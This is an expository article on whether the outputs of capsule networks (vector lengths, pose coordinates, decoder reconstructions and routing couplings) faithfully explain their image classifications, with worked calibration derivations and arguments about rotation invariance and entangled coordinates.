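# Whether the class capsule of a capsule network faithfully explains its image classifications

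## What a class capsule is and what a faithful explanation requires

A capsule network is a type of artificial neural network used mainly to classify images. An ordinary neuron outputs one number, while a capsule is a group of neurons that together output a vector, a short list of numbers that describes one thing in the image, such as a pen stroke or a whole digit. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues set out the idea in 2011, and *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) introduced the version that most later work copies or modifies. The last layer of that network has one capsule, called a class capsule, for each class the network can predict.

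A class capsule's output is a vector whose Euclidean length represents the probability that the class is present in the image. The vector's coordinates represent properties of the object, such as width or slant, and in this role it is called the pose vector. Convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers when capsules appeared, end in a single score per class, and their pooling layers discard much of the information about where things are. Capsule networks therefore gained a reputation as classifiers that come with their own explanation. That reputation depends on the assumption that the numbers and pictures a user gets from the class capsule are the ones that produced the decision.

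### One digit through the network

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, each a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. The test images that Sabour and colleagues print include a 5 that their network classified as a 3. This is a good example to use because people most want an explanation when a classifier makes a mistake.

The first layer slides 256 small filters across the image and records how strongly each one responds at each position. A second layer of filters combines these responses into 1,152 primary capsules, with 32 kinds at every point of a 6-by-6 grid and 8 numbers in each capsule. Each primary capsule should represent a part of the digit, such as a curve or the end of a stroke. But the filter sizes imply that each one draws on a window of 17 by 17 pixels, more than a third of the image's area, and the windows of neighbouring capsules overlap in all but two rows or columns.

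Each primary capsule then multiplies its 8 numbers by a learned matrix to get a vote, 16 numbers that predict a class capsule's vector. It has a separate matrix for each of the ten classes, so it produces ten votes, and the whole layer produces 11,520.

Routing then determines how much each vote counts. Each primary capsule has a coupling coefficient for each of the ten class capsules, which weights its vote for that class. A primary capsule's ten coefficients always sum to 1, and each starts at 0.1. In each round, the network adds up the votes for every class, weighted by these coefficients, and squashes the sum. Squashing shrinks a short vector to almost zero length and a long one to a length just under 1, without changing its direction. The network then takes the scalar product of each vote and the resulting class vector, which is large when the vote is long and points the same way. Votes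 that agree with the class vector get a higher coefficient in the next round, which lowers the coefficients on the same capsule's votes for other classes.

Suppose, for example, that one primary capsule's vote for the 3 scores 1 in this comparison and its nine other votes score 0. Its coupling to the 3 rises from 0.10 to 0.23, and its other couplings fall to about 0.085 each. If the scores repeat in the second round, its coupling to the 3 is 0.45 in the third. The vector for the 3 also moves towards the votes that agreed with it, so early agreement tends to increase later agreement.

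Sabour and colleagues recommend three rounds and found that more rounds tend to make the network overfit its training images. The matrices stay fixed after training, but the network recalculates the couplings for every image. It is less clear what the procedure optimises than how it runs. *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) reports that there are few mathematically rigorous studies of this question but many numerical experiments.

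After the third round, the network has ten class capsules of 16 numbers each, and it predicts the class with the longest capsule. For the specimen digit, that was 3. The network is trained with the margin loss, which penalizes a length below 0.9 for the true class and above 0.1 for any other class. The loss has a separate term for each class because an image may contain more than one digit, so the ten lengths need not sum to 1.

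The last component is the decoder, an extra network of three layers that takes the 16 numbers of a single class capsule, with the other nine capsules set to zero, and redraws the image from them. In training it always receives the capsule of the correct class. The difference between the redrawn and original pixels adds a second, much smaller penalty, which trains the class capsule to retain details of how this particular digit looks. With three rounds of routing, adding the decoder reduced the error on the MNIST test images from 0.35% to 0.25%, compared with 0.39% for a convolutional network that Sabour and colleagues trained as a baseline. After training, the lengths of the class capsules determine the predicted class, and the decoder is not used in the decision.

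Sabour and colleagues ran the decoder twice on the misread digit. It produced a 5 from the capsule for 5 and a 3 from the capsule for 3. They take these two reconstructions to explain how the network confuses the two digits in this image. The reconstructions are suggestive, but a reader cannot tell from them which strokes made the vector for 3 longer than the vector for 5.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

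In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. They wrote about language models, but the distinction isn't specific to text. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds right but has nothing to do with how the model reached that prediction.

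Asking people whether an explanation looks good therefore cannot establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanation is not enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this system, even though none of the highlights would accurately describe how the model works.

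A proper test must be one that the explanation can fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction and makes this condition explicit. It cites a well-known example from 2018. If a method gives the same output after someone replaces the model's weights with random ones, it explains nothing about the model. For explanations that rank parts of the input, Jacovi and Goldberg describe erasure, in which deleting the highest-ranked parts should change the decision and deleting the lowest-ranked parts should not. Another common test compares similar inputs that lead to similar outputs, whose explanations should not differ widely.

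Explanations also differ in when they arise. A post-hoc method starts from a trained model and tries to recover the reasons for its output. Grad-CAM, for instance, uses the gradients of a class score to highlight the image regions that influenced that score. A built-in explanation consists of quantities the model computes on the way to its answer, such as the lengths, coordinates and couplings in a capsule network. The decoder doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it is trained with the rest of the network but runs after the decision.

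Jacovi and Goldberg advise testing whether built-in explanations are faithful, just as one would for post-hoc methods, because "inherently interpretable" is itself a claim that needs evidence. Their example is attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights the words of its input. Researchers had treated attention weights as inherently interpretable until several papers in 2019 cast doubt on their faithfulness. The example is relevant to capsule networks because Sabour and colleagues describe routing as a kind of parallel attention mechanism.

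Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simplifies, so a critic can nearly always find an input on which it fails, and calling it "not faithful" for that reason is of little use. They would rather know for which models, tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to rely on.

### Four claims about the class capsule

A user of a capsule network may hear four claims: that a class capsule's length is a probability, that its coordinates are reasons for the prediction, that the redrawn image shows what the network extracted from the picture, and that the couplings show which parts mattered. Krishna, Mamidisetti and colleagues (2026) make versions of all four within a few lines of *Capsule-enhanced hierarchical vision transformers for rare disease classification from medical images*. Their network puts class capsules on top of a transformer, a network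 built around attention, and sorts X-rays into five diagnostic categories. The claims need separate treatment because different facts would make them true.

The network picks the class with the longest vector, so a user who sees the lengths sees the quantity that decided the classification. Whether a length is also a probability is in doubt. It would be if the lengths were calibrated, so that 80% of all predictions with a length of 0.8 were right. Keeping the length between 0 and 1 does not ensure this, and the meaning of a given length also depends on the training target. *Multi-Scale Fruit Capsules* (Chattoraj, Pratiher and colleagues, 2026) recognises fruit in photographs with a capsule network whose margin loss uses 0.4 and 0.2 in place of 0.9 and 0.1. The paper still describes the length as the likelihood of the class. In its network, a length of 0.5 fully satisfies the penalty for a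 fruit that is present, whereas in the 2017 network it would fall well short of the required 0.9.

The coordinates must meet two conditions. First, a coordinate must track a property that a person can name, and it must track the same property from image to image. *One-Shot Identification with Different Neural Network Approaches* (Mohr and Frochte, 2026) states that capsules contain properties intelligible to humans, and Sabour and colleagues found that one of the 16 coordinates almost always controls the width of the redrawn digit. But the design does not guarantee this. *Learning with Capsules*, a survey by De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues (2022), notes that capsule networks do not constrain the poses they learn to be interpretable geometric forms.

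The other condition is that the property made a difference to the class. The final score depends only on the class vector's length, so two vectors of equal length get the same score even if they point in different directions. A coordinate might therefore describe the digit's slant accurately even though the slant had no bearing on the result, in which case the coordinate would not explain the classification.

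The redrawn image has a similar problem, and the decoder adds another. The decoder has learned from tens of thousands of digits what digits look like, so it can fill in a stroke that the capsule hardly specifies. The image shows what the network took from the picture only if its visible features come from the class capsule rather than the decoder's training. It explains the decision only if those features also affected the capsule lengths. The drawings of the misread 5 don't establish either point.

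The most direct test of couplings is erasure. If couplings show which parts counted, then removing the image regions with high couplings to the winning class should shorten its vector, and removing regions with low couplings should have little effect. There are reasons for caution, though. A coupling multiplies a vote, so a high coupling on a very short vote contributes almost nothing. The couplings of each primary capsule also sum to 1 across the classes, not across the image, so a capsule over blank background has as much weight to distribute as one in the middle of a stroke. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, rejected the idea that couplings represent relations between parts and wholes, and it has been disputed since.

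### Capsule networks in 2025 and 2026

Capsule networks showed early promise. When trained on upright digits and tested on slightly rotated, stretched or sheared ones, the 2017 network reached 79% accuracy, while a comparable convolutional network reached 66%. But capsule networks have lagged behind other models on large photographs. According to Mitterreiter and colleagues, the best capsule model up to 2023 classified 60.07% of images correctly on ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs, while the best models of other types exceeded 90%. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues observed in 2022 that the yearly number of publications on capsule networks was levelling off.

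Research on capsule networks continues mostly on smaller, specialised image sets, and much of it is medical. Papers from 2026 apply capsules to X-rays, ultrasound images of the gallbladder and thermal images of diabetic foot ulcers. Outside medicine, capsules have been applied to the fruit photographs, and Mohr and Frochte's one-shot study compares images of industrial parts and of faces. None of the medical systems is in routine use. Khoulqi and El Ouazzani (2025), in *Advancing Medical Decision-Making with AI*, report that no capsule-based diagnostic tool has obtained regulatory approval. They attribute this to the amount of computation routing requires, the lack of large prospective trials and immature software.

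The 2017 design is also still used as a baseline. Mohr and Frochte (2026), in *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data*, ran it without the decoder and got 96.6% accuracy on MNIST, below the 99.65% that Sabour and colleagues had reported for that configuration. Results evidently depend on the particular trained network as well as on the architecture.

Many recent systems also depart from the original architecture, and this affects which of the four claims can apply to them. In *GBCapsNet*, the gallbladder network of Golla, Siddaramappa and colleagues (2026), the capsule outputs pass through further layers before they become class scores, so a capsule's length alone no longer determines the score. *Multimodal deep feature fusion with transformer for brain tumor classification*, from April 2026, uses a capsule network as one of three sources of features. Chattoraj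 and colleagues keep the original class capsules and describe their direction as carrying pose, but they use Grad-CAM to show why their network recognised a fruit.

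## Reading the capsule's length as a probability

Papers from 2025 still describe the length of a class capsule as the probability of the class. Two examples are *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* and *Enhancing Antimicrobial Molecule Prediction via Dynamic Routing Capsule Networks*, whose network has one capsule for a positive result and one for a negative result. Sabour and colleagues intended the length to be read this way. They used the length of the capsule's vector to represent whether a digit is present, instead of a separate unit that outputs a probability, which they note would be the obvious approach.

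The squashing function and the margin loss are meant to make the capsule's length behave like a probability. The squashing function keeps the length below 1, and the margin loss trains it towards particular values. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, count both among the five components that distinguish a capsule network from an ordinary convolutional one.

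### The squashing function

Before squashing, a class capsule's vector is the weighted sum of the votes for that class, and it can have any length. If that length is s, the length after squashing is

s² / (1 + s²)

An input length of 1/3 gives 0.1, an input length of 1 gives 0.5, and an input length of 3 gives 0.9. The result approaches 1 as the input grows but never reaches it.

This formula is closely related to how statisticians turn scores into probabilities. If the squashed length were a probability, the odds would be s², which is 9 to 1 for an input length of 3, even for 1, and 1 to 9 for 1/3. *An EM Algorithm for Capsule Regression* (Saul, 2021) compares the squashing function to logistic regression, the standard model for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.

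If the summed vector of every class capsule were doubled, an input length of 1 would become 2, and the squashed length would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, although the image had not changed. The squashing function gives no basis for choosing between these two values. Sabour and colleagues let training set the scale, so the meaning of a length depends on the margin loss.

### The margin loss

For one class capsule of length v, the margin loss is

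T · max(0, 0.9 − v)² + 0.5 · (1 − T) · max(0, v − 0.1)²

where T is 1 if the class is present in the image and 0 if it is absent. Only one of the two terms applies to any given image, and a length beyond its target of 0.9 or 0.1 costs nothing.

The factor of 0.5 halves the loss for errors on absent classes. A length of 0.4 for a digit that is present misses its target by 0.5 and adds 0.25 to the loss, while a length of 0.6 for an absent digit misses by the same amount but adds only 0.125. Sabour and colleagues introduced the factor because nine of the ten digits are absent from any MNIST image, and without it, early training would shrink the vectors of all the class capsules.

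The loss has a separate term for each of the ten classes, so each length is trained to indicate whether its own class is present, without being compared with the other lengths. Sabour and colleagues relied on this when they trained networks on images of two different digits laid on top of each other, with bounding boxes that overlapped by 80% on average. Both classes are present in such an image, so both lengths should be at least 0.9 and their sum at least 1.8.

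When an image can contain only one digit, however, the probabilities of the ten digits must sum to 1, and the capsules' lengths might not. Similarly, for the antimicrobial network, each molecule belongs to one of two classes, but the margin loss allows the same molecule to have lengths of 0.7 and 0.6, which sum to 1.3.

Saul's model avoids this problem. It divides the squared length of each capsule's vector by the sum of all the squared lengths. If two capsules have input lengths of 3 and 1, the 2017 squashing function gives 0.9 and 0.5, whereas Saul's rule gives 0.9 and 0.1. He also trains the model by maximum likelihood, which favours parameters that make the correct labels most probable. His model is much simpler than a full capsule network, with a single layer of capsules and no routing. He tested it on images of handwritten digits and clothing.

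### The best length for an uncertain image

Suppose a smudged digit could be a 3 or a 5, and 3 is the right answer for a share p of all the images that look exactly like it. What length should the capsule for 3 have? The answer below is our own derivation from the margin loss formula, not a result from Sabour and colleagues. It applies to an ideal network that can give every image whatever length minimises the expected loss.

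For a length v between 0.1 and 0.9, the expected loss is

p · (0.9 − v)² + 0.5 · (1 − p) · (v − 0.1)²

The first term falls as v increases and the second rises. The sum is smallest where the two effects cancel, which happens when

p · (0.9 − v) = 0.5 · (1 − p) · (v − 0.1)

Solving for v gives

v = (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p)) / (p + 0.5(1 − p))

This is a weighted average of the two targets, 0.9 and 0.1. The weight on 0.9 is p, and the weight on 0.1 is half of 1 − p. The table gives the result for three probabilities, along with the results for two altered versions of the loss.

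| True probability | Best length, 2017 loss | Best length if both kinds of error cost the same | Best length if the targets were 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The altered versions separate the two sources of distortion. The targets of 0.9 and 0.1 pull every length towards the middle, and the factor of 0.5 pushes lengths up. With both changes made, the best length would equal the true probability.

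With the 2017 constants, the capsule's length equals the probability only at about 0.82. The length is slightly below the probability above that point and exceeds it below that point, by as much as 17 percentage points when the true probability is around 0.26. A length of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of one in three. If an image gave no information, so that each of the ten digits had a probability of 0.1, every capsule would have a length of about 0.25, for a total of almost 2.5.

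Distorting the probability in this way doesn't change the order of the lengths, because the best length always rises with the true probability. In an ideal network, the longest capsule therefore belongs to the most probable class, and sorting images by the length of the capsule for 3 would order them from most to least likely to be a 3.

Unlike this ideal, real networks learn from a limited number of images and cannot adjust the length for each image independently. The decoder's penalty also acts on the vector of the correct class and may alter its length. For an image that is certainly a 3, the margin loss is zero at any length from 0.9 up to 1, so it does not favor 0.97 over 0.91.

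The distortion depends on the constants. In the fruit network of Chattoraj and colleagues, the targets are 0.2 and 0.4, so the best length for any uncertain image lies between those values.

### What the measurements show

The standard way to check calibration is to sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, the share of its predictions that were right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) presents this comparison in two forms. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, and a calibrated model follows the diagonal. The expected calibration error is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. For example, if 900 predictions have 95% confidence and are right 99% of the time, and another 100 have 60% confidence and are right half the time, the error is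 4.6%.

Capsule lengths do not fit the strictest definition of calibration, which *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) applies to models whose class scores sum to 1. A weaker definition checks only the winning class's score, and a third checks each class separately as a yes-or-no question.

Quetscher, Kaufmann and Frochte took the third option in *Investigation of Capsule Networks Regarding their Potential of Explainability and Image Rankings* (2022). They trained a network very similar to the 2017 one on EMNIST letters, a dataset of handwritten letters in 26 classes, and tested it on 800 images per class. They plotted the share of images that belonged to a class against the length of that class's capsule, combining all 26 letters in one curve.

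The curve rises steadily, so longer capsules were more often right, but it departs from the diagonal. Quetscher and colleagues take the rise as strong support for ranking images by length, which was their main purpose. They acknowledge that they did not calibrate the network, and they give no figure for the calibration error. Because the curve combines the letters, lengths that are too high for one letter could also offset lengths that are too low for another. They nevertheless state in their abstract that the length "can be interpreted as predicted probability". The evidence supports the ranking better than it supports that statement. They also found that the network redraws letters more accurately from longer capsules, but this finding concerns the decoder and isn't evidence about calibration.

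One of their test images shows how reading capsule lengths as probabilities can mislead. It is labelled B, but it could be a small b with a piece missing or a small h. The B capsule has a length of 0.46 and the H capsule 0.59. As probabilities, these would add up to 1.05, even before counting the other 24 letters. If the network were ideal and used the 2017 constants, the lengths would correspond to probabilities of about 29% and 44%, leaving 27% for the other letters. For another B in the same set, the B capsule has a length of only 0.29, but the network still classifies the image correctly because the next longest capsule, for H, has a length of 0.23.

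A study of proteins provides a more detailed curve. Fang, Shang and Xu (2018), in *Improving Protein Gamma-Turn Prediction Using Inception Capsule Networks*, trained a capsule network to predict whether an amino acid belongs to a gamma-turn, a type of tight bend in a protein chain. They tested it on 19,594 samples from 5,000 proteins and sorted the lengths of the capsule for turns into 20 bins. In each bin they calculated the precision, the share of predicted turns that really were turns. The curve they fitted to the results is

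precision = 1.084v² − 0.203v + 0.147

This gives a precision of about 0.32 at a length of 0.5 and about 0.84 at 0.9. On the curve, the length overstates the precision between about 0.14 and 0.97. The fit is only approximate, since it gives an impossible precision of 1.03 at a length of 1. The precision at 0.5 is very close to the one in three calculated for an ideal network with the margin loss. But the values at 0.9 are further apart, and Fang and colleagues do not state which loss they used, so the study does not confirm the calculation.

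Fang and colleagues suggest using the curve to convert a length into a confidence estimate. This is a sensible remedy for a score that ranks well and is poorly calibrated, but the conversion is valid only for a similar mix of cases. They studied the network on balanced data, with as many turns as non-turns, but say there are usually about 30 non-turns for each turn. A precision of 0.84 on balanced data means the odds of a turn are about 5.3 to 1. With 30 times as many non-turns of the same kind, the odds would be 5.3 to 30, and a length of 0.9 would indicate a turn only about 15% of the time. The same problem would affect a medical image classifier trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients and then used for screening.

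Few papers report calibration errors for capsule networks on images. In 2026, Golla and colleagues measured the expected calibration error of their gallbladder network for three divisions of the images into training and test sets. The error was 0.99% when they trained on 70% of the images, 1.31% with 60% and 3.53% with 50%. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw class scores by a single fitted number before converting them to probabilities, reduced the errors to between 0.32% and 0.56%. The fitted numbers were all below 1, which means the network had been underconfident.

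These errors are small, but they are weak evidence about capsule length because the scores came from the layers after the capsules and from a softmax, which forces the class scores to sum to 1. The scores are underconfident, as one would expect from a margin loss that does not reward scores above 0.9. This may be a coincidence, because the calculation for separate lengths does not apply to scores that must sum to 1.

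The test was also easier than a clinical one because Golla and colleagues split the dataset by image. It has 10,692 images from 1,782 patients, or six per patient. If they split it randomly into halves, about 97% of the patients had images in both. They warn that splitting by image probably makes their results look too good.

Tavakoli, Chandra and Bravo (2025), in *Capsule Network–Based Multimodal Fusion for Mortgage Risk Assessment from Unstructured Data Sources*, are more careful about what the length means. Their system predicts mortgage defaults from elevation maps, financial news and measures of its sentiment. It uses capsule length as the confidence score for the maps and different formulas for the other two sources. They state that "confidence" does not mean a calibrated probability, that equal scores from different sources need not be equally reliable, and that they did not assess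 the scores' calibration.

Other researchers have tried to build uncertainty into the network itself. *Capsule Routing via Variational Bayes* (2019) introduced a routing method that treats the capsules' parameters as uncertain, but left calibrated predictions to future work. A survey of methods for MRI scans, *Brain Tumor Diagnosis Using Machine Learning*, describes BayesCap, a capsule network that Afshar and colleagues designed to refer uncertain brain scans to experts. It classified 68.3% of the images correctly, compared with 78% for an ordinary capsule network on the same dataset of 3,604 images. The survey describes this loss of accuracy as expected, since the aim was to model uncertainty.

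Other neural networks can be poorly calibrated too. Golla and colleagues cite the 2017 calibration paper's finding that modern neural networks in general are poorly calibrated, although *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that some newer families are both highly accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet. Even a network with a better loss, such as Saul's, would need testing before anyone relied on its probabilities.

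### What the length can explain

The distortion doesn't change the order of the lengths, so the lengths in the 2017 network show exactly which class it chose and how close the decision was. For the ambiguous EMNIST letter, a user can see that H came first and B second, with a margin of 0.13.

The distortion matters when someone acts on the capsule's length. Suppose a hospital accepts any diagnosis whose capsule is longer than 0.5, believing that such a diagnosis is more likely right than wrong. With an ideal network and the 2017 constants, it would accept some diagnoses with only a slightly better than one-in-three chance of being right. In the gallbladder and mortgage systems, the longest capsule may not match the final decision.

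Even where the length decides the class, it does not explain the decision. Saying that the network chose H because the capsule for H was longest only restates its decision rule. The highest score of a convolutional network is faithful in the same sense and explains just as little. A reason would have to identify what made the vector for H longer than the vector for B, such as a gap at the bottom of the letter, and a single number cannot identify that. If the class capsule contains such reasons, they must be in its 16 coordinates.

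## Reading the capsule's vector as a description of the object

Nobody decides in advance what the 16 coordinates of a class capsule will mean, so someone has to work out after training what each one represents. Sabour and colleagues expected meanings to emerge during training because the decoder receives the vector of only one digit at a time. To redraw many different 2s from 16 numbers, the network has to use those numbers for the ways in which 2s differ, such as slant or tail length.

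### Naming a coordinate by changing it

The standard method is to change one coordinate and look at the image the decoder produces. The experimenter runs an image through the network and adds a fixed amount to one coordinate of the correct class capsule's vector, leaving the other 15 unchanged. Sabour and colleagues used amounts from −0.25 to 0.25 in steps of 0.05, which gives a row of 11 decoded images for each coordinate. If the digit grows steadily wider along the row, the experimenter names the coordinate "width".

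On MNIST, one coordinate almost always controlled width, but others were harder to name. Sabour and colleagues print six rows of drawings and give two of them double labels, "scale and thickness" and "width and translation". In one row only the stroke thickness changes, and in the other three a local part of the digit changes. For a 6, separate coordinates control the length of the upper stroke and the size of the loop. Sabour and colleagues do not report how many of the 16 coordinates had an obvious name.

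Changing one coordinate by 0.25 is a larger change than it looks. If a vector of length 0.95 is spread evenly over 16 coordinates, each coordinate is about 0.24, so adding 0.25 roughly doubles one of them. The vector's length then rises to 1.04, but the squashing function keeps all lengths below 1. At the ends of a row, the decoder may therefore be reconstructing from a vector that no image could produce.

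The drawings also depend on the decoder. Punjabi, Schmid and Katsaggelos (2020), in *Examining the Benefits of Capsule Neural Networks*, object that the 2017 test explored the decoder rather than the capsule network. An experiment by Gu and colleagues supports this objection. Gu and colleagues attached the same kind of decoder to convolutional networks that had 160 outputs and no routing. When the decoder received all 160 numbers, changing one hardly affected the drawing. When it received only the 16 numbers for the correct class, changing one visibly altered the digit, and adding the squashing function strengthened the effect. Networks without routing can therefore also have coordinates with visible effects.

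### Mixed properties in measured ranges

In *Towards the Characterization of Representations Learned via Capsule-based Network Architectures*, Tawalbeh and Oramas (2023) replaced the customary range with the smallest and largest values that the coordinates took when trained networks processed real images. On MNIST, the range was −0.55 to 0.5, about twice as wide as the customary one. It varied by digit, with the capsule for 5 using the whole range and the capsule for 2 staying between −0.2 and 0.3. On SVHN, a collection of colour photographs of house numbers, the range was −0.6 to 0.6.

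They took 12 values from each range and replaced one coordinate at a time with each value. They did this for the 2017 network and for a network with EM routing, which Hinton, Sabour and Frosst introduced in 2018. In EM routing, a capsule stores the pose in a 4-by-4 matrix and has a separate number for the probability that the object is present. Both networks classified at least 98% of the MNIST test images correctly, but only 91% and 80% on SVHN.

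Changing a single coordinate altered both the rotation and the thickness of the digit in the 2017 network's drawings of the digits 1 to 4. The same coordinate controlled different features in different classes. The network with EM routing behaved similarly. Tawalbeh and Oramas concluded that capsule networks might be interpretable but that their representations are entangled, meaning that one coordinate changes several visible properties.

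The overall range can push some coordinates to values that a given digit never produces, so Tawalbeh and Oramas repeated the test on the digits 2, 8 and 9 with each digit's own range. Rotation and thickness still changed together in some rows, and brightness and shape did in others, so extreme values alone do not explain the mixing. The choice of range still matters. In two newer capsule networks, the customary range barely changed the drawings, while the measured range visibly rotated and deformed them.

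They also fed the altered drawings back into the networks. The 2017 network still recognised most of them, whereas the EM network's accuracy fell as the substituted values approached the maximum. The decoder has separate inputs for each digit, so it can go on drawing a 3 from the capsule for 3 even when the coordinates change a great deal. The 2017 network's result is therefore weak evidence that the altered properties have no effect on the class, and the test reveals little about what decided the original classification.

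Tawalbeh and Oramas judged the mixing by looking at examples and did not count how many coordinates were affected. Gu and colleagues measured something close to that count on MNIST. They made several versions of each image, for instance at different angles, and calculated how much each coordinate of the correct capsule varied across them. Their score is zero when all the coordinates vary equally and rises as the variation concentrates in fewer of them. By their formula, with natural logarithms, a property confined to one of 16 coordinates would score 2.77.

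The capsule network scored 0.003 for rotation, and its highest score for any of six kinds of change was 0.046, for vertical shifts. The same network without routing scored 0.033 and 0.319. Gu and colleagues give no score for randomly chosen coordinates, so the comparison is easier to interpret than the absolute values. It indicates that routing spreads each property over more coordinates.

### Why a coordinate's meaning changes between classes

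The same coordinate can describe different properties in different classes because the 2017 decoder has separate inputs for each class, as *DeepCaps* (Rajasegaran, Jayasundara and colleagues, 2019) pointed out. The decoder has 160 inputs, 16 for each digit. The seventh coordinates of the capsules for 9 and 1 reach it through different inputs with separate weights, so training doesn't push them to represent the same property. In one of the paper's examples, changing the same coordinate made a 7 shorter, made a 1 taller and rotated a 9. A user of the 2017 network would therefore have to name the coordinates separately for each class, which would take 160 names for the ten digits.

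Their remedy was to give the decoder only the vector of the chosen class, through one set of inputs that all the classes share. In their trained models, one coordinate always stretched the digit vertically and another always controlled its thickness. They say this design guarantees that each coordinate means the same thing in every class. That claim is too strong, because a decoder can respond differently to one coordinate depending on the values of the others. Still, their examples show much better agreement between classes.

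Sharing the inputs did not completely separate the properties. Rajasegaran and colleagues found that several coordinates could affect the same attribute and that coordinates with low variance produced mixed changes. *β-CapsNet* (2022) makes the same criticism of the 2017 decoder and also shares the inputs between classes, as part of a method for learning disentangled capsules.

### The argument from length

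Shahroudnejad, Mohammadi and Plataniotis (2018), in *Improved Explainability of Capsule Networks*, argue that a capsule's vector can help explain why a network detected an object. But the 2017 network classifies an image by comparing only the lengths of its class capsules' vectors, so even coordinates with clear and stable names might not explain its decision.

An example with two coordinates shows the problem. Let the first coordinate of the capsule for 3 be positive for wide digits and negative for narrow ones, and let the second be positive for digits that lean right and negative for those that lean left. A wide 3 that leans right has the vector (0.72, 0.54), whose length is

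√(0.72² + 0.54²) = 0.9

A narrow 3 that leans left has the vector (−0.72, −0.54), which points in the opposite direction from the wide 3's vector and also has a length of 0.9. If the next longest capsule has a length of 0.6 for both images, the network classifies both as a 3 by the same margin. The coordinates describe both digits correctly, but the wide digit's width cannot be the reason it was classified as a 3, since the narrow digit produced the same result.

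The margin loss also depends only on the lengths of the capsules' vectors, so it doesn't favor one direction over another. The decoder's penalty does depend on direction, but encoding details of the digit's appearance lowers it whether or not the class depends on those details.

Peer, Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez (2019), in *Limitation of Capsule Networks*, proved a related result for whole networks. Reversing the sign of every input to a capsule layer reverses the sign of every vote and every class vector. Because both change sign, their scalar products stay the same, and so do the couplings and the lengths of the class vectors. The network therefore cannot distinguish an input from its negative. Peer and colleagues confirmed this by training networks to distinguish positive from negative numbers. None of the 600 networks with standard routing did better than chance.

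This proof has exceptions that matter for the 2017 design. Another 600 networks, which had a bias (a learned constant that breaks the symmetry), solved the task with high accuracy. The primary capsules of the 2017 network also come from a layer whose outputs are never negative, so a set of primary capsules and its exact negative cannot both occur. These exceptions do not affect the argument from length, because it concerns only the final comparison of class vectors.

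With EM routing, the network compares the capsules' separate probabilities instead of their lengths. Peer and colleagues proved that these probabilities also stay the same when all the poses change sign, so a pose and its opposite can have the same score.

### The rotation argument

In the equations of the 2017 network, the 16 axes along which people read a class vector are no different from any rotated set of axes. Rotating the axes of a trained network would therefore produce another network that behaves identically.

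Multiplying each of the 1,152 matrices that produce votes for 3 by the same rotation rotates the capsule for 3. All the votes for 3 rotate together, and so does their weighted sum. Squashing does not affect direction, so the class vector rotates by the same amount. Its scalar product with each vote stays the same, so routing gives the same couplings. The vector's length is also unchanged, and so is the margin loss. If the weights connecting this capsule to the decoder's first layer are changed to match, the decoder produces exactly the same image as before, with the same penalty.

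The table applies a rotation of 45 degrees to the earlier example. It assumes that one unit in the decoder responds only to width.

| | Original network | Rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| Vector of the capsule for 3 | (0.72, 0.54) | (0.89, −0.13) |
| Length of the vector | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One of the votes for 3 | (0.50, 0.20) | (0.49, −0.21) |
| Scalar product of the vote and the vector | 0.47 | 0.47 |
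| Weights of the decoder's width unit | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Input to the width unit | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Effect of adding 0.1 to the first coordinate | Width rises by 0.10 | Width and slant both rise by 0.07 |

The perturbation test detects the difference in the last row. It would find a clean coordinate for width in the original network and an entangled one in the rotated network, even though both networks give the same lengths, couplings and drawings for every image. Their losses are also equal, so the loss does not favour the cleaner one. There are infinitely many such rotations, and each of the ten class capsules can have its own.

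This makes it risky to divide the length among the coordinates. The squared length is the sum of the squared coordinates, and each coordinate's share of that sum depends on the choice of axes. Width accounts for 64% of it in the original network. In the rotated network, the first coordinate accounts for 98%, although the decision and everything that led to it are the same.

The argument also affects how to read an experiment by Shahroudnejad and colleagues, who trained a network on MNIST whose class capsules had only two coordinates. Changing either coordinate altered both the thickness and the shape of the digit. They also plotted the vectors of the detected digits and found that those for 1 and 7, 6 and 9, and 3 and 5 overlapped, which they took as a sign that the network was likely to confuse these digits. The digits do look alike, but if the decoder has separate inputs for each class,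 as in the 2017 network, rotating the capsule for 7 by 90 degrees would change the overlap without changing any prediction.

The shared decoder of Rajasegaran and colleagues uses one set of weights for all the capsules, so they can no longer rotate independently, though they can still all rotate together. Sharing the decoder therefore helps a coordinate keep the same meaning across classes, but does not make that meaning simple.

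The axes can depend on the training algorithm as well as the loss. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) studied other models in which matching rotations of the weights leave the loss unchanged. Ordinary gradient descent treats the rotated versions alike, but Adam, a popular training algorithm, does not, because it adjusts the step size separately for each coordinate. Singh trained pairs of small transformers that initially computed the same function but whose attention-head weights were rotated relative to each other. The two networks stayed equivalent up to rounding error when trained with gradient descent. When trained with Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end the weight products that determine attention differed by 56%.

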